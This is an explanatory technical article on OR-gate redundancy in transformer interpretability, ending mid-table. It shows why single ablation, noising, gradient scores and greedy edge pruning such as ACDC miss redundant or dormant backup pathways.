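# OR-gate redundancy in neural networks and why single and greedy ablation miss it

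## What ablation measures and what redundancy means here

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. In ablation, one of its standard experiments, a researcher disables part of the network, runs it again and records how much worse the behaviour gets. A large decline shows that the part mattered for that behaviour.

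When two parts of a network can each do the same job alone, disabling either one changes little, so a researcher who tests parts one at a time will wrongly score both as unimportant. Interpretability researchers call this OR-gate redundancy, after the electronic device whose output is on when at least one of its inputs is on. Anyone who wants to switch a behaviour off, or claim to explain it fully, needs to find both parts.

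### Components, edges and circuits

Most of this work concerns transformers, the network design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. It begins as an encoding of the token. Attention heads then bring in information from other positions, and MLP layers (blocks of simple units, or neurons) transform what they find at a single position. Each of them reads the stream, computes something and adds the result back in, so the stream at the end is a plain sum:

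final stream = token encoding + output of component 1 + output of component 2 + …

The network rescales this sum to a standard size and converts it into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the network assigns to it as the next token.

A component here is any part of the network that a researcher treats as one unit, usually an attention head or an MLP layer. Much of this research uses GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) uses newer models that have between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers. An edge is a direct connection from one component's output to a later component. Because outputs accumulate in the residual stream, a head in the second layer can feed a head in the ninth directly. A circuit is a subset of components and edges that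 someone proposes to explain a behaviour.

Contributions to the residual stream add up, but the effects of removing them need not, because later components read the stream and compute something different when a term is missing. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) makes the same distinction between attribution, which can be linear, and intervention, which is not. Redundancy is one reason the two can give different results.

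### What goes in a removed component's place

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studies indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Its main measure is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

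To remove one head, a researcher must replace its output with something else, because a transformer has no "off" value for it. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Wang and colleagues object that zero is arbitrary, since later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, and zeroing it can then disturb computation unrelated to names. Mean ablation uses the head's average output over a set of reference prompts. This erases whatever varies between those prompts (which name the head outputs) and keeps whatever stays constant (that it outputs a name at all). Resample ablation uses the head's output on one other input.

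That other input is often a corrupted version of the first. If the sentence about Mary and John is the clean input, a corrupted input might be "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", which has the same grammar but no repeated name, and so no single right answer. Wang and colleagues computed their averages over three-name sentences like this one because every IOI sentence repeats a name, and an average over those would have preserved that information. Noising means putting corrupted values into a clean run, and denoising means restoring clean values in a corrupted run.

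The choice of corruption determines what the experiment can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a prompt about which country a person leads. The swap exposes components that track the person, but not those that register only that the answer should be a country, since those behave identically on both prompts. A poorly chosen corruption can even reverse a result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, corrupted IOI prompts by adding random noise to the encoding of the repeated name, and a head that normally helps by flagging the repetition appeared harmful. They recommend swapping in a similar word instead, which keeps the network in states it would ordinarily reach.

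How much the replacement value matters depends on what the researcher removes. Oskin, using a model with GPT-2 small's design, picked out a small set of components for each prediction. Removing the set changed the prediction at similar rates, in 81% of cases with zeros, 74% with means and 75% with resampled values. Keeping only the set and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33% of cases with zeros, 5% with means and 3% with resampled values. The figure for zeros is higher because much of what the other components write lowers the predicted token's score, and zeroing them removes that effect.

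Researchers must also choose between ablating a component, which changes the input to every later component, and ablating a single edge, which changes the input to only one of them. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven published studies and found that no two made all these choices the same way. An ablation score depends on the procedure as well as the network, so scores from different procedures may not be comparable.

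### Damage and the three gates

With the procedure fixed, write F for the average performance on the task, M for the full model and S for a set of components. The damage done by ablating S is the fall in performance:

d(S) = F(M) − F(M without S)

If removing a head lowered GPT-2 small's logit difference on IOI from 3.56 to 3.00, that head's damage would be 0.56. Damage can also be negative. Wang and colleagues found two heads that lower the correct name's logit, and replacing their direct contribution raises the logit difference.

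Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, sort the ways in which several inputs can feed one receiving component into three types. In an OR gate any one input suffices, so damage appears only when all of them are gone. In an AND gate the receiver needs every input, and losing any one does the full damage. In an additive gate (Chen and colleagues write ADDER) each input contributes its own amount and the amounts sum. For two inputs A and B that together carry one unit of performance, the damages look like this, with an arbitrary split in the last row:

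| Gate | d(A) | d(B) | d(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

Activations in real networks are continuous, so the effects of ablation are graded rather than all-or-nothing. Researchers count a component as part of a circuit only if its effect passes a threshold they choose. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, points out that applying this threshold turns graded effects back into yes-or-no causes, so the problems of the all-or-nothing case return.

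Whether two components form an OR gate also depends on the prompts. Mueller imagines one component that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts country names. On a narrow set of questions the first two may look interchangeable, but more varied questions would show that they do different jobs. Similarly, Wang and colleagues say that training is unlikely to produce perfectly redundant components, but that redundancy becomes more likely when the researcher looks at only a small part of what the model does. An OR gate found on IOI sentences may therefore not be an OR gate on other inputs.

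### Two parallel circuits

Wang and colleagues describe an imaginary model to explain how to test a proposed circuit. The model contains two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, that share no parts. The chains run in parallel and an OR operation combines their results, so either chain can do the task alone. Breaking any link in a chain disables that chain. Let performance be 1 when the task succeeds and 0 when it fails.

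Faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. To measure it, a researcher knocks out everything outside the circuit C and computes the gap |F(M) − F(C)|, where a small gap is good. C₁ alone scores 1 and so does the full model. The gap is zero, and C₁ is perfectly faithful. (For the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed in GPT-2 small, the gap was 0.46, or 13% of the full logit difference.)

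A circuit C is complete if it contains every part the model M uses or can fall back on. The test removes a subset K of the circuit from both C and M and compares their scores. The difference |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every choice of K. If the proposed circuit is C₁ and K is all of C₁, the circuit is left empty and scores 0, while the model still has C₂ and scores 1. This is the largest possible gap, so C₁ is badly incomplete, although it is faithful. By symmetry, the same is true of C₂, and only a circuit containing both passes the test.

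Minimality requires that the circuit have no unnecessary components. In the combined circuit, removing any single component is harmless because the other chain still works, so testing components one at a time would give the absurd result that all of them are unnecessary. Wang and colleagues therefore require only that, for each component v, there is some set K of other circuit components such that removing v makes a large difference once K has been removed. For any link in C₁, K can be C₂, because losing that link destroys the behaviour once the second chain is gone.

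Faithfulness and completeness conflict when the circuit must also be small. A search that rewards faithfulness and penalises size will keep one chain and drop the other, which is correct under its objective. Chen and colleagues work out which edges each criterion requires for AND, OR and additive gates. The smallest set of edges that gives the best faithfulness has every AND edge, every additive edge and any one edge from each OR gate. The smallest set that gives the best completeness has every OR edge, every additive edge and any one edge from each AND gate. A circuit that satisfies both criteria needs all the edges from all three gates, so it is larger than the smallest circuit for either criterion alone.

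Their completeness test is newer than that of Wang and colleagues and takes less computation. The original test covers all subsets of the circuit, and a circuit of 26 heads, the number in the IOI circuit, has more than 67 million. The newer test removes the whole circuit from the model once and checks whether the task fails. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) puts faithfulness and completeness on a common scale, on which an ideal circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. A completeness of 0 means that none of the behaviour survives once the circuit is removed. C₁ would score 1 on both, so the newer test detects the missing chain. It is less strict about AND gates, though, because removing one input to an AND gate already breaks it, so a circuit that lists only that input passes.

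### Saturated inputs and dormant backups

Two quite different mechanisms produce the OR row of the table.

In the first, called saturation, both components are active all the time and the unit that receives them has reached its ceiling. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example of a small network whose output behaves like min(1, i₁ + i₂), rising with the sum of two inputs until it reaches 1 and then staying there. When both inputs are 1, their sum is twice what the output needs to reach its ceiling, so setting either input to 0 leaves the output at 1. Setting both to 0 reduces it to 0. Neither input changes in response to the loss of the other.

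In the second mechanism, one component produces the whole output and the other is inactive until the first is removed. Suppose A outputs 1, B takes A as input and outputs 1 − A, and the network's result is A + B. In the intact network, A contributes 1 and B contributes 0. If A is removed, B's output rises to 1 and the result stays the same. Removing B alone also changes nothing, but removing both reduces the result to 0. The damages from removing A, B and both are therefore 0, 0 and 1, the same as under saturation.

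Philosophers of causation have long distinguished these cases, and Mueller applies their distinction to neural networks. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, the shattering is overdetermined, which corresponds to saturation. If Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle a moment later, her throw preempts his, which corresponds to dormancy.

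Researchers can distinguish saturated inputs from a dormant backup by recording each component's output before and after removing the other. Saturated inputs are active in the intact run and need not change when one is removed. A dormant backup changes its output when the component it replaces is removed, so it must be downstream of that component for the removal to affect it. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, saw this pattern in a language model with 7 billion parameters. When they ablated attention layer 18 on a factual prompt, layer 20 increased its direct contribution to the model's preferred answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed.

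In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that, in the intact network, a perfectly dormant backup and a component with no role can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect, so no score computed from those quantities can tell them apart. The best-known real example is GPT-2 small's backup heads, which contribute mainly after other heads are ablated.

In practice, compensation is usually partial, so ablating the primary component still has a visible effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a figure of about 70% from the Hydra work. But a smaller effect than expected does not prove that a backup exists. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, traced part of the compensation, possibly 30%, to the final rescaling step. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the network divides by a smaller number and every remaining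 contribution grows a little, even though no other component has changed what it does.

When Mueller wrote in 2024, preemption had documented examples in large language models, but simultaneous overdetermination (saturation) had none. Mueller thought that several causes of one effect in a neural network would more often add together than duplicate each other, in which case ablating any one of them would reveal its contribution. Saturation is also harder to search for than preemption, because removing the components already known can expose a dormant backup, but two saturated inputs may both still be unknown.

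## Why removing one component at a time misses an OR gate

Take a small network in which two components, x and y, feed one output. On the clean input both have the value 1, on the corrupted input both have the value 0, and ablating a component sets it to 0. The output is x OR y, x AND y, or the average (x + y)/2, which is an additive gate with equal shares. The damages follow the same pattern as in the earlier gate table, and a new column adds the interaction:

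| Output | d(x) | d(y) | d(x,y) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x OR y | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| x AND y | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (x + y)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

The last column is the joint damage minus the sum of the single damages:

interaction = d(x,y) − d(x) − d(y)

Adding single damages to estimate joint damage assumes that the interaction is zero. This is correct for the average. For the AND gate, the sum is 2, twice the true joint damage, because the same loss is counted once for each input. For the OR gate, the sum is 0, and the entire loss comes from the interaction. Single ablations never measure d(x,y), so they cannot distinguish the inputs of an OR gate from two components that have no effect on the output. They also give the wrong joint damage for an AND gate, but they do identify both of its inputs.

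Interactions in larger networks are seldom such round numbers, though both signs occur. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tested a published simulation of the fruit fly's walking circuit, which has one stimulus neuron, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons. Their score for deterioration in the walking rhythm is 0.017 for the intact circuit. It rises to 0.912 when they remove any one of the three interneurons, and stays at 0.912 when they remove any two. The interaction between two interneurons is therefore about −0.9, close to that of a perfect AND gate.

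GPT-2 small has a partial OR gate on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes a phrase like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) scored the model by the average logit of the valid year endings minus that of the invalid ones. Ablating one early MLP layer lowered this score by 0.374 and ablating the next lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the separate drops, 0.891, by an interaction of about 0.216. Single ablation therefore shows that both layers matter here but understates their combined effect.

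Researchers use the word "redundancy" for different patterns of ablation results. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated eight triplets of features (directions extracted from a model's activations) in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. For features from the same biological pathway, the joint effect averaged 0.59 of the summed single effects. Across all eight triplets, including one that mixed two pathways, the joint effect exceeded the sum in only 7 of 5,000 measurements. Kendiukhov calls this redundancy and infers that the model has no gates that need several features at once. That does not follow, because ablating all the inputs to an AND gate together also does less damage than the sum of ablating each alone. The results are instead evidence against OR gates among those features.

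### Noising and denoising miss different gates

All the damages above come from noising. Denoising starts from the corrupted run, where all three outputs are 0. If r is the performance that restoring a clean value recovers, the results are:

| Output | r(x) | r(y) | r(x,y) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x OR y | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| x AND y | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| (x + y)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

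Denoising one component at a time gives the opposite result to noising, finding both inputs of the OR gate and neither input of the AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Each input of an OR gate is sufficient but not necessary, and the reverse is true for an AND gate.

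Chen and colleagues prove the result for gates with any number of inputs, assuming for simplicity that the gate connects directly to the network's output. Noising recovers every input of AND gates, denoising recovers every input of OR gates, and both recover every input of additive gates. Most methods for finding circuits use noising, which is why they miss OR gates in practice.

Denoising can find the components of an OR gate, but it misses components that have an effect only in combination. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the encodings of both words, but denoising identifies only the neuron. If only the head is restored, "Peace" is still corrupted and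 the neuron lacks one of the two words it needs, while restoring the neuron's output supplies the result of every earlier step.

### What makes a gate an OR gate

The label OR or AND depends on which input the researcher calls clean, because the two tables describe the same gates from opposite starting points. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request whenever either of two harm detectors fires. If the clean prompt sets off both detectors and the behaviour under study is refusal, the detectors form an OR gate, since silencing one leaves the refusal in place. If the prompts are swapped, so that the clean one is harmless and the behaviour under study is compliance, the same detectors form an AND gate, since compliance needs both to stay silent and activating either one ends it. This is De Morgan's law: "not (x or y)" is equivalent to "(not x) and (not y)". *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) includes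 this convention in its definitions, assigning the state 1 to clean activations and 0 to corrupted ones.

When a prompt activates only one of the detectors, ablating that detector ends the refusal, so single ablation finds it. Varied prompts can therefore reveal the inputs of an OR gate one by one, which is partly why Mueller recommends them.

Whether a gate looks like an OR gate also depends on the performance metric. Suppose an additive gate outputs the average (x + y)/2, both inputs are 1, and the model passes when the output exceeds 0.4. Removing one input leaves 0.5, which passes, and removing both leaves 0, which fails, so the gate looks like an OR gate. If the threshold is 0.6 instead, removing either input causes a fail, so the same gate looks like an AND gate.

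*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images that conflict with what the models learned in training. In one of them, Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the answer from training. Ablating all 21 changed the model's answer on some examples, and on 85.5% of those, ablating any single head left the answer unchanged. In another model, PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%. Ablating individual heads still lowered the logit margin of the answer from training by 0.2 to 1.7, so the heads were making separate contributions, each too small to change the answer by itself. Counting only changed answers makes this look like an OR gate. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using a continuous metric such as the logit difference when searching for components, because pass/fail metrics hide such contributions.

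Finally, whether a gate appears depends on what the researcher treats as a component. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, used Tracr, a tool that converts a written program into a transformer, so the role of each part is known. One program detects the letter A followed by B. If the list of components includes the finished "A then B" detector, an additive formula predicts the output perfectly. If the list for the same network includes only "the previous letter is A" and "the current letter is B", an additive formula explains about half of the variation in the detector, and explaining the rest requires adding the product of the two as a term.

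### OR gates with more than two inputs

Suppose any one of three components x, y and z is sufficient. Removing one or two of them causes no damage, so every pair interaction is also 0. Damage appears only when all three are removed. In general, an OR gate with n inputs shows no damage until all n are removed, so testing every pair rules out only two-way OR gates. Some structures fall between OR (k = 1) and AND (k = n) because any k of the n inputs suffice. In these, damage first appears when n − k + 1 inputs are removed.

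Gong and colleagues use a standard expansion to write the effect of removing any set as a sum of single effects, pair interactions, three-way interactions and so on. The three-way term is

interaction(x,y,z) = d(x,y,z) − d(x,y) − d(x,z) − d(y,z) + d(x) + d(y) + d(z)

For a three-way OR gate this is 1 − 0 + 0 = +1. For a three-way AND gate every damage is 1, so it is 1 − 3 + 3, which is also +1. The sign therefore distinguishes the two gates for pairs but not for triples. To tell three-way gates apart, a researcher has to look at the single damages and pair interactions, which are all 0 for the OR gate but 1 and −1 respectively for the AND gate.

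Three-way terms occur in language models. Erramilli removed three groups of attention heads from GPT-2 small on the IOI task, separately and in every combination. The three-way term left after accounting for single and pair effects was 0.319 logits with mean ablation and 0.601 with zero ablation. These figures are for whole groups, so they do not show that any three individual heads form a gate.

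The number of tests grows quickly with the number of components removed together. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about 17 million sets of four. The largest model that Li and Subramani tested has 1,188 heads and MLP layers, which make about 705,000 pairs and 279 million triples. Each test also has to run on many prompts. Sampling sets at random does not help much if interactions are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues drew 24 random pairs in the fly simulation, and all of them had an interaction of exactly zero.

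Removing components in groups can take fewer tests than removing them one at a time. The researcher removes a large group and discards all of it if the behaviour survives. If the behaviour breaks, the researcher splits the group and tests the parts. Finding k necessary components among n takes on the order of k log n tests, provided that every group whose removal breaks the behaviour contains a component that is necessary by itself.

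An OR pair violates that condition. Removing a group that contains both x and y causes a failure. If the split separates them, removing either half alone passes the test, but removing both destroys the behaviour. Mahdavi and colleagues therefore test the combined removal again before accepting it. In artificial 12-unit systems with known structure, this second test failed 72.7% of the time when the system contained an OR pair and never when it was additive or contained an AND pair. Such a failure is a useful sign of redundancy, but with the extra tests, the method is no longer guaranteed to need only a small number of them.

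### What a noising score contains

Vaidyanathan and colleagues explain the gap between noising and denoising with causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides the total effect of a cause among the routes it takes. Let M be the component under test. In a transformer, the residual stream always carries some information around M, and other heads in the same layer add more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the bypass. M and its bypass can each be in a clean or a corrupted state, which gives four runs of the model. In the OR gate, M is x and the bypass carries y:

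| Run | M | Bypass | Output of x OR y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | clean | 1 |
| Noising | corrupted | clean | 1 |
| Denoising | clean | corrupted | 1 |
| Corrupted | corrupted | corrupted | 0 |

They define three quantities from these outputs:

- The natural indirect effect (NIE) is the clean output minus the noising output. This is the damage d(M).
- The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the denoising output minus the corrupted output. This is the recovery r(M).
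- The mediated interaction (INT) is the clean output minus the noising output, minus the denoising output, plus the corrupted output.

Substituting the definitions gives

NIE = PIE + INT

For the OR gate, PIE is 1 − 0 = 1, INT is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, and NIE is 1 − 1 = 0. The interaction cancels the effect x has by itself, so noising x gives zero. For the AND gate, PIE is 0, INT is +1, and NIE is 1. For the average, PIE and NIE are both 0.5 and INT is 0.

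Mean ablation has no PIE or INT because all four runs need a real corrupted prompt, and no input produces the average activation. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow a later convention in using "PIE" for what Judea Pearl originally called the "natural indirect effect".

NIE and PIE measure the same change in M from two different starting points, one with the bypass clean and one with it corrupted. They differ only if M's influence on the output changes between those points, which in calculus means that the output is a curved function of the residual stream. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

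|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × C

where δ_M is the change in M's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in the bypass, and C is the greatest curvature of the later layers in the region between the four runs. If any of the three factors is zero, so is INT.

The formula x + y − xy gives the OR of x and y when both are 0 or 1. Its slope with respect to x is 1 − y, so x has full influence when y is 0 and none when y is 1. Both changes and the curvature have size 1, so the bound on the size of INT is 1, which the OR gate reaches. The average has a constant slope and no curvature, so its INT is 0 however far apart the prompts are.

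The sign of INT is easy to confuse with the sign of the interaction in the first table. For an OR gate, INT is −1 and the interaction between x and y is +1. INT is x's contribution when the rest of the network is working minus its contribution when the rest is not, and an OR input contributes less when the rest is working. The interaction is the damage from losing x after y is gone minus the damage from losing x while y is present, and for an OR gate the first is greater. In a network with only two inputs, INT and the interaction are always equal and opposite.

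This relation no longer holds in a larger network, because INT involves one component and everything else, while the pair interaction involves only two particular components. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that had a negative INT but almost no interaction with the heads they were thought to back up. A negative INT is evidence that something else can replace the component, but it isn't enough to identify the replacement.

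### How much the two directions disagree in practice

If INT were always small, the choice between noising and denoising would hardly matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by NIE and again by PIE, and computed the rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. These are some of the results:

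| Task | What the corrupted prompt changes | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | Swaps the two names | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | One pronoun | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | The two digits of the starting year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Uses three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
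| IOI | Uses three new names, none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-Than | The two digits of the starting year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small differ only in the corrupted prompt, and changing it moved the correlation from 0.919 to 0.509. The bound predicts the direction of this change, since closer prompts mean smaller changes in M and in its bypass. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also moved the activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean to their corrupted values, and the size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

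A low correlation between the two rankings does not show that a model is full of OR gates, because AND-like dependence makes the rankings differ just as much. The rankings can also correlate highly while missing the same components, because any component that behaves identically on both prompts scores zero in both directions. For example, when the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the names, a name is still repeated, and four heads that help process the repetition drop out of the top 26 by NIE. When the corrupted prompt uses three new names instead, one of those heads ranks second.

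Researchers often test search methods on Tracr models, which are small and have known circuits, but these models have almost no interaction to detect, so they are a poor test of whether a method copes with OR gates. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured INT in all 129 Tracr programs in the public collection InterpBench. In 99 of them, it was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

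The cause is how Tracr builds a transformer. It stores each variable of the program in a separate part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. INT can arise only where an operation combines the patched variable with another one that also differs between the prompts, for example by comparing two counts. Elsewhere the effects add. A method can therefore score well on these models without being tested on the problem that an OR gate poses.

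### Overdetermination and preemption

A single noising test applies an idea about causation from the philosopher David Lewis. As Mueller recounts, Lewis proposed in 1973 that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Lewis later noted that this dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary. For example, when both inputs to an OR gate are active, removing either one alone leaves the output unchanged. The output therefore depends on neither input, yet it would be odd to conclude that nothing caused it.

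The tables above apply directly to overdetermination, where both inputs are active at once. Noising gives each input a score of 0, and denoising gives each a score of 1. Preemption, where one input is a dormant backup, is harder, and denoising does not fully solve it.

We can see why by adding a signal s to the earlier example of a dormant backup. The signal is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The primary component now outputs A = s, the backup outputs B = s × (1 − A), and the result is still A + B.

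| Intervention | A | B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, clean prompt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noise B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Noise A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None, corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Denoise A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Denoise B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Noising misses both components, as with any OR gate. Denoising finds A but misses B, because B is 0 on the clean prompt and restoring that value changes nothing. B's NIE, PIE and INT are all 0, even though its interaction with A under noising is +1. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, which is accurate for joint removal. However, their advice that denoising finds every input of an OR gate on the first pass applies only when all the inputs are active on the clean prompt.

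Mueller recommends both ablating a component when it is active and injecting a high activation when it is not. Injecting the value 1 into B on the corrupted prompt would produce the behaviour and reveal the backup. But it is hard to know what to inject, because B is inactive in the ordinary clean run. In the table for this network, B is active only in the run where the researcher has already noised A.

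Mueller also considers the objection that missing a few components is acceptable when there are so many combinations to test. He replies that the omissions may not be random. If networks encode some kinds of behaviour more redundantly than others, single ablations will consistently miss the mechanisms behind those behaviours, making the account of the network biased as well as incomplete. Mueller does not think this requires a different theory of causation. Researchers can intervene on any part of a neural network as often as they like, so a test based on "what would happen without it" can still work if it covers combinations of components and injections as well as single removals.

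## How greedy edge removal and gradient scores lose a backup pathway

Testing every combination of components in a large model takes too much computation, so automated methods approximate this search. Some delete edges one after another, some estimate every edge's effect from gradients, and some train an adjustable switch for each edge. In their standard noising form, deletion and trained switches keep only one input of an OR gate, and simple gradient scores detect neither input.

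### The ACDC algorithm

The best-known greedy search is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed to automate what researchers had been doing by hand. The user supplies clean prompts, matching corrupted prompts, a graph G of the model's components and edges, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then runs as follows:

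1. Set the working subgraph H equal to the full graph G.
2. Sort the components so that the output comes first and the input last.
3. Take the next component v in this order and go through its parents, the components whose outputs v reads.
4. For each parent w, temporarily remove the edge w → v by giving v the value that w has on the corrupted prompt.
5. Compute how much further this moves H's predictions from the full model's: KL(G‖H without w → v) − KL(G‖H).
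6. If the increase is less than τ, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise put it back.
7. After the last component, return H.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had identified all 68.

Step 5 compares the new subgraph with H, which already lacks every edge deleted so far. An edge's score therefore depends on which edges the search tested before it. The testing order doesn't matter when the edges' effects are additive, but at an OR gate it determines which edges the search keeps.

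### One OR gate in a toy transformer

Conmy and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a transformer with one layer, two attention heads and an MLP. Both heads always output 1. Calling these outputs x and y, the MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Ablation sets a head's output to 0.

| x | y | 1 − x − y | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
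| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

ACDC removes the edge from one head and, because the output doesn't change, leaves it out. It then tests the other head. With both edges gone the output falls to 0, so ACDC keeps the second edge. The resulting circuit contains only whichever head ACDC tested last.

Lowering τ cannot prevent this, because the first deletion has exactly zero effect. It can help when the redundancy is partial. In the Greater-Than example from the previous section, ablating two early MLP layers had effects of 0.374 and 0.517 separately and 1.107 together. A greedy search over those two layers with τ = 0.3 would keep both. With τ = 0.55, it would delete the first layer it tested and keep the other, whose effect would then be 0.733 or 0.590, depending on the order.

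With a low threshold, ACDC also keeps many other edges. When Conmy and colleagues ran it on IOI with τ = 0.00398, it kept 443 edges, including some from heads that the original IOI study had not identified.

Conmy and colleagues ran two rival methods on the same toy model. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP), which keeps the components with the highest gradient-based scores, found neither head. Subnetwork Probing (SP), which trains a mask (a set of numbers that determine how much of each component to keep), found one. Both methods also returned the model's input node, which they include by default although this gate does not use it. SP also returned two more inputs to one of the heads, and Conmy and colleagues could not explain why.

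### Two chains that meet at an OR gate

The loss is larger when each input to the gate is the end of a longer pathway. Suppose two chains of three edges each carry the same signal:

input → a₁ → a₂ → OR

input → b₁ → b₂ → OR

A seventh edge runs from the OR gate to the output. The signal is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. ACDC works backwards from the output:

| Edge tested | Output without it | Decision |
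|---|---|---|
| OR → output | 0 | Keep |
| a₂ → OR | 1 | Delete |
| b₂ → OR | 0 | Keep |
| a₁ → a₂ | 1 | Delete |
| b₁ → b₂ | 0 | Keep |
| input → a₁ | 1 | Delete |
| input → b₁ | 0 | Keep |

Once the search removes a₂ → OR in the second test, nothing in the a chain can reach the output, so removing a₁ → a₂ and input → a₁ later has no effect. The b chain is now the only path to the output, which makes every edge in it essential. If the search tests b₂ → OR before a₂ → OR, it removes the b chain instead.

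Starting from the input would still lose one of the chains. Greedy removal eliminates whichever chain contains the first edge it tests, because a single break disables the whole chain. A component in the lost chain survives only if it also feeds something that the remaining circuit uses.

Conmy and colleagues treat the order in which ACDC tests a component's parents as a setting. By default, ACDC tests later layers before earlier ones and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads before lower-numbered ones. For one task they reversed the order of head numbers because this gave better results. Head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so when two heads in the same layer are interchangeable, the numbering determines which pathway the researcher sees.

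One remedy is to run the search in several orders, which *LAWFUL* (2026) does in part. Its algorithm adds components until the set performs well enough, then prunes that set in eight random orders and returns only the smallest circuit. This is sensible if the aim is a small circuit, but it discards the differences between the runs, which are the evidence of redundancy.

Keeping the union of the runs would preserve that evidence. In the two-chain network, a random order is equally likely to delete either chain. The chance that eight independent orders all delete the same one is 2 × (1/2)⁸, or 1 in 128, so the union would almost certainly contain both. OR gates with more inputs would need more runs, because each run keeps only one input. Conmy and colleagues' IOI search took eight minutes on one graphics processor, so eight runs would take about an hour. But the search time grows with the number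 of edges, and the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama has 3.88 million.

### Why reordering does not find a dormant backup

Both chains above are active in the intact network. The dormant backup from the previous section, where A = s, B = s × (1 − A) and the result is A + B, behaves differently. On the clean prompt, where s is 1, ACDC begins with the two edges into the output:

| Edge tested | Output without it | Decision |
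|---|---|---|
| A → output | 0 | Keep |
| B → output | 1 | Delete |

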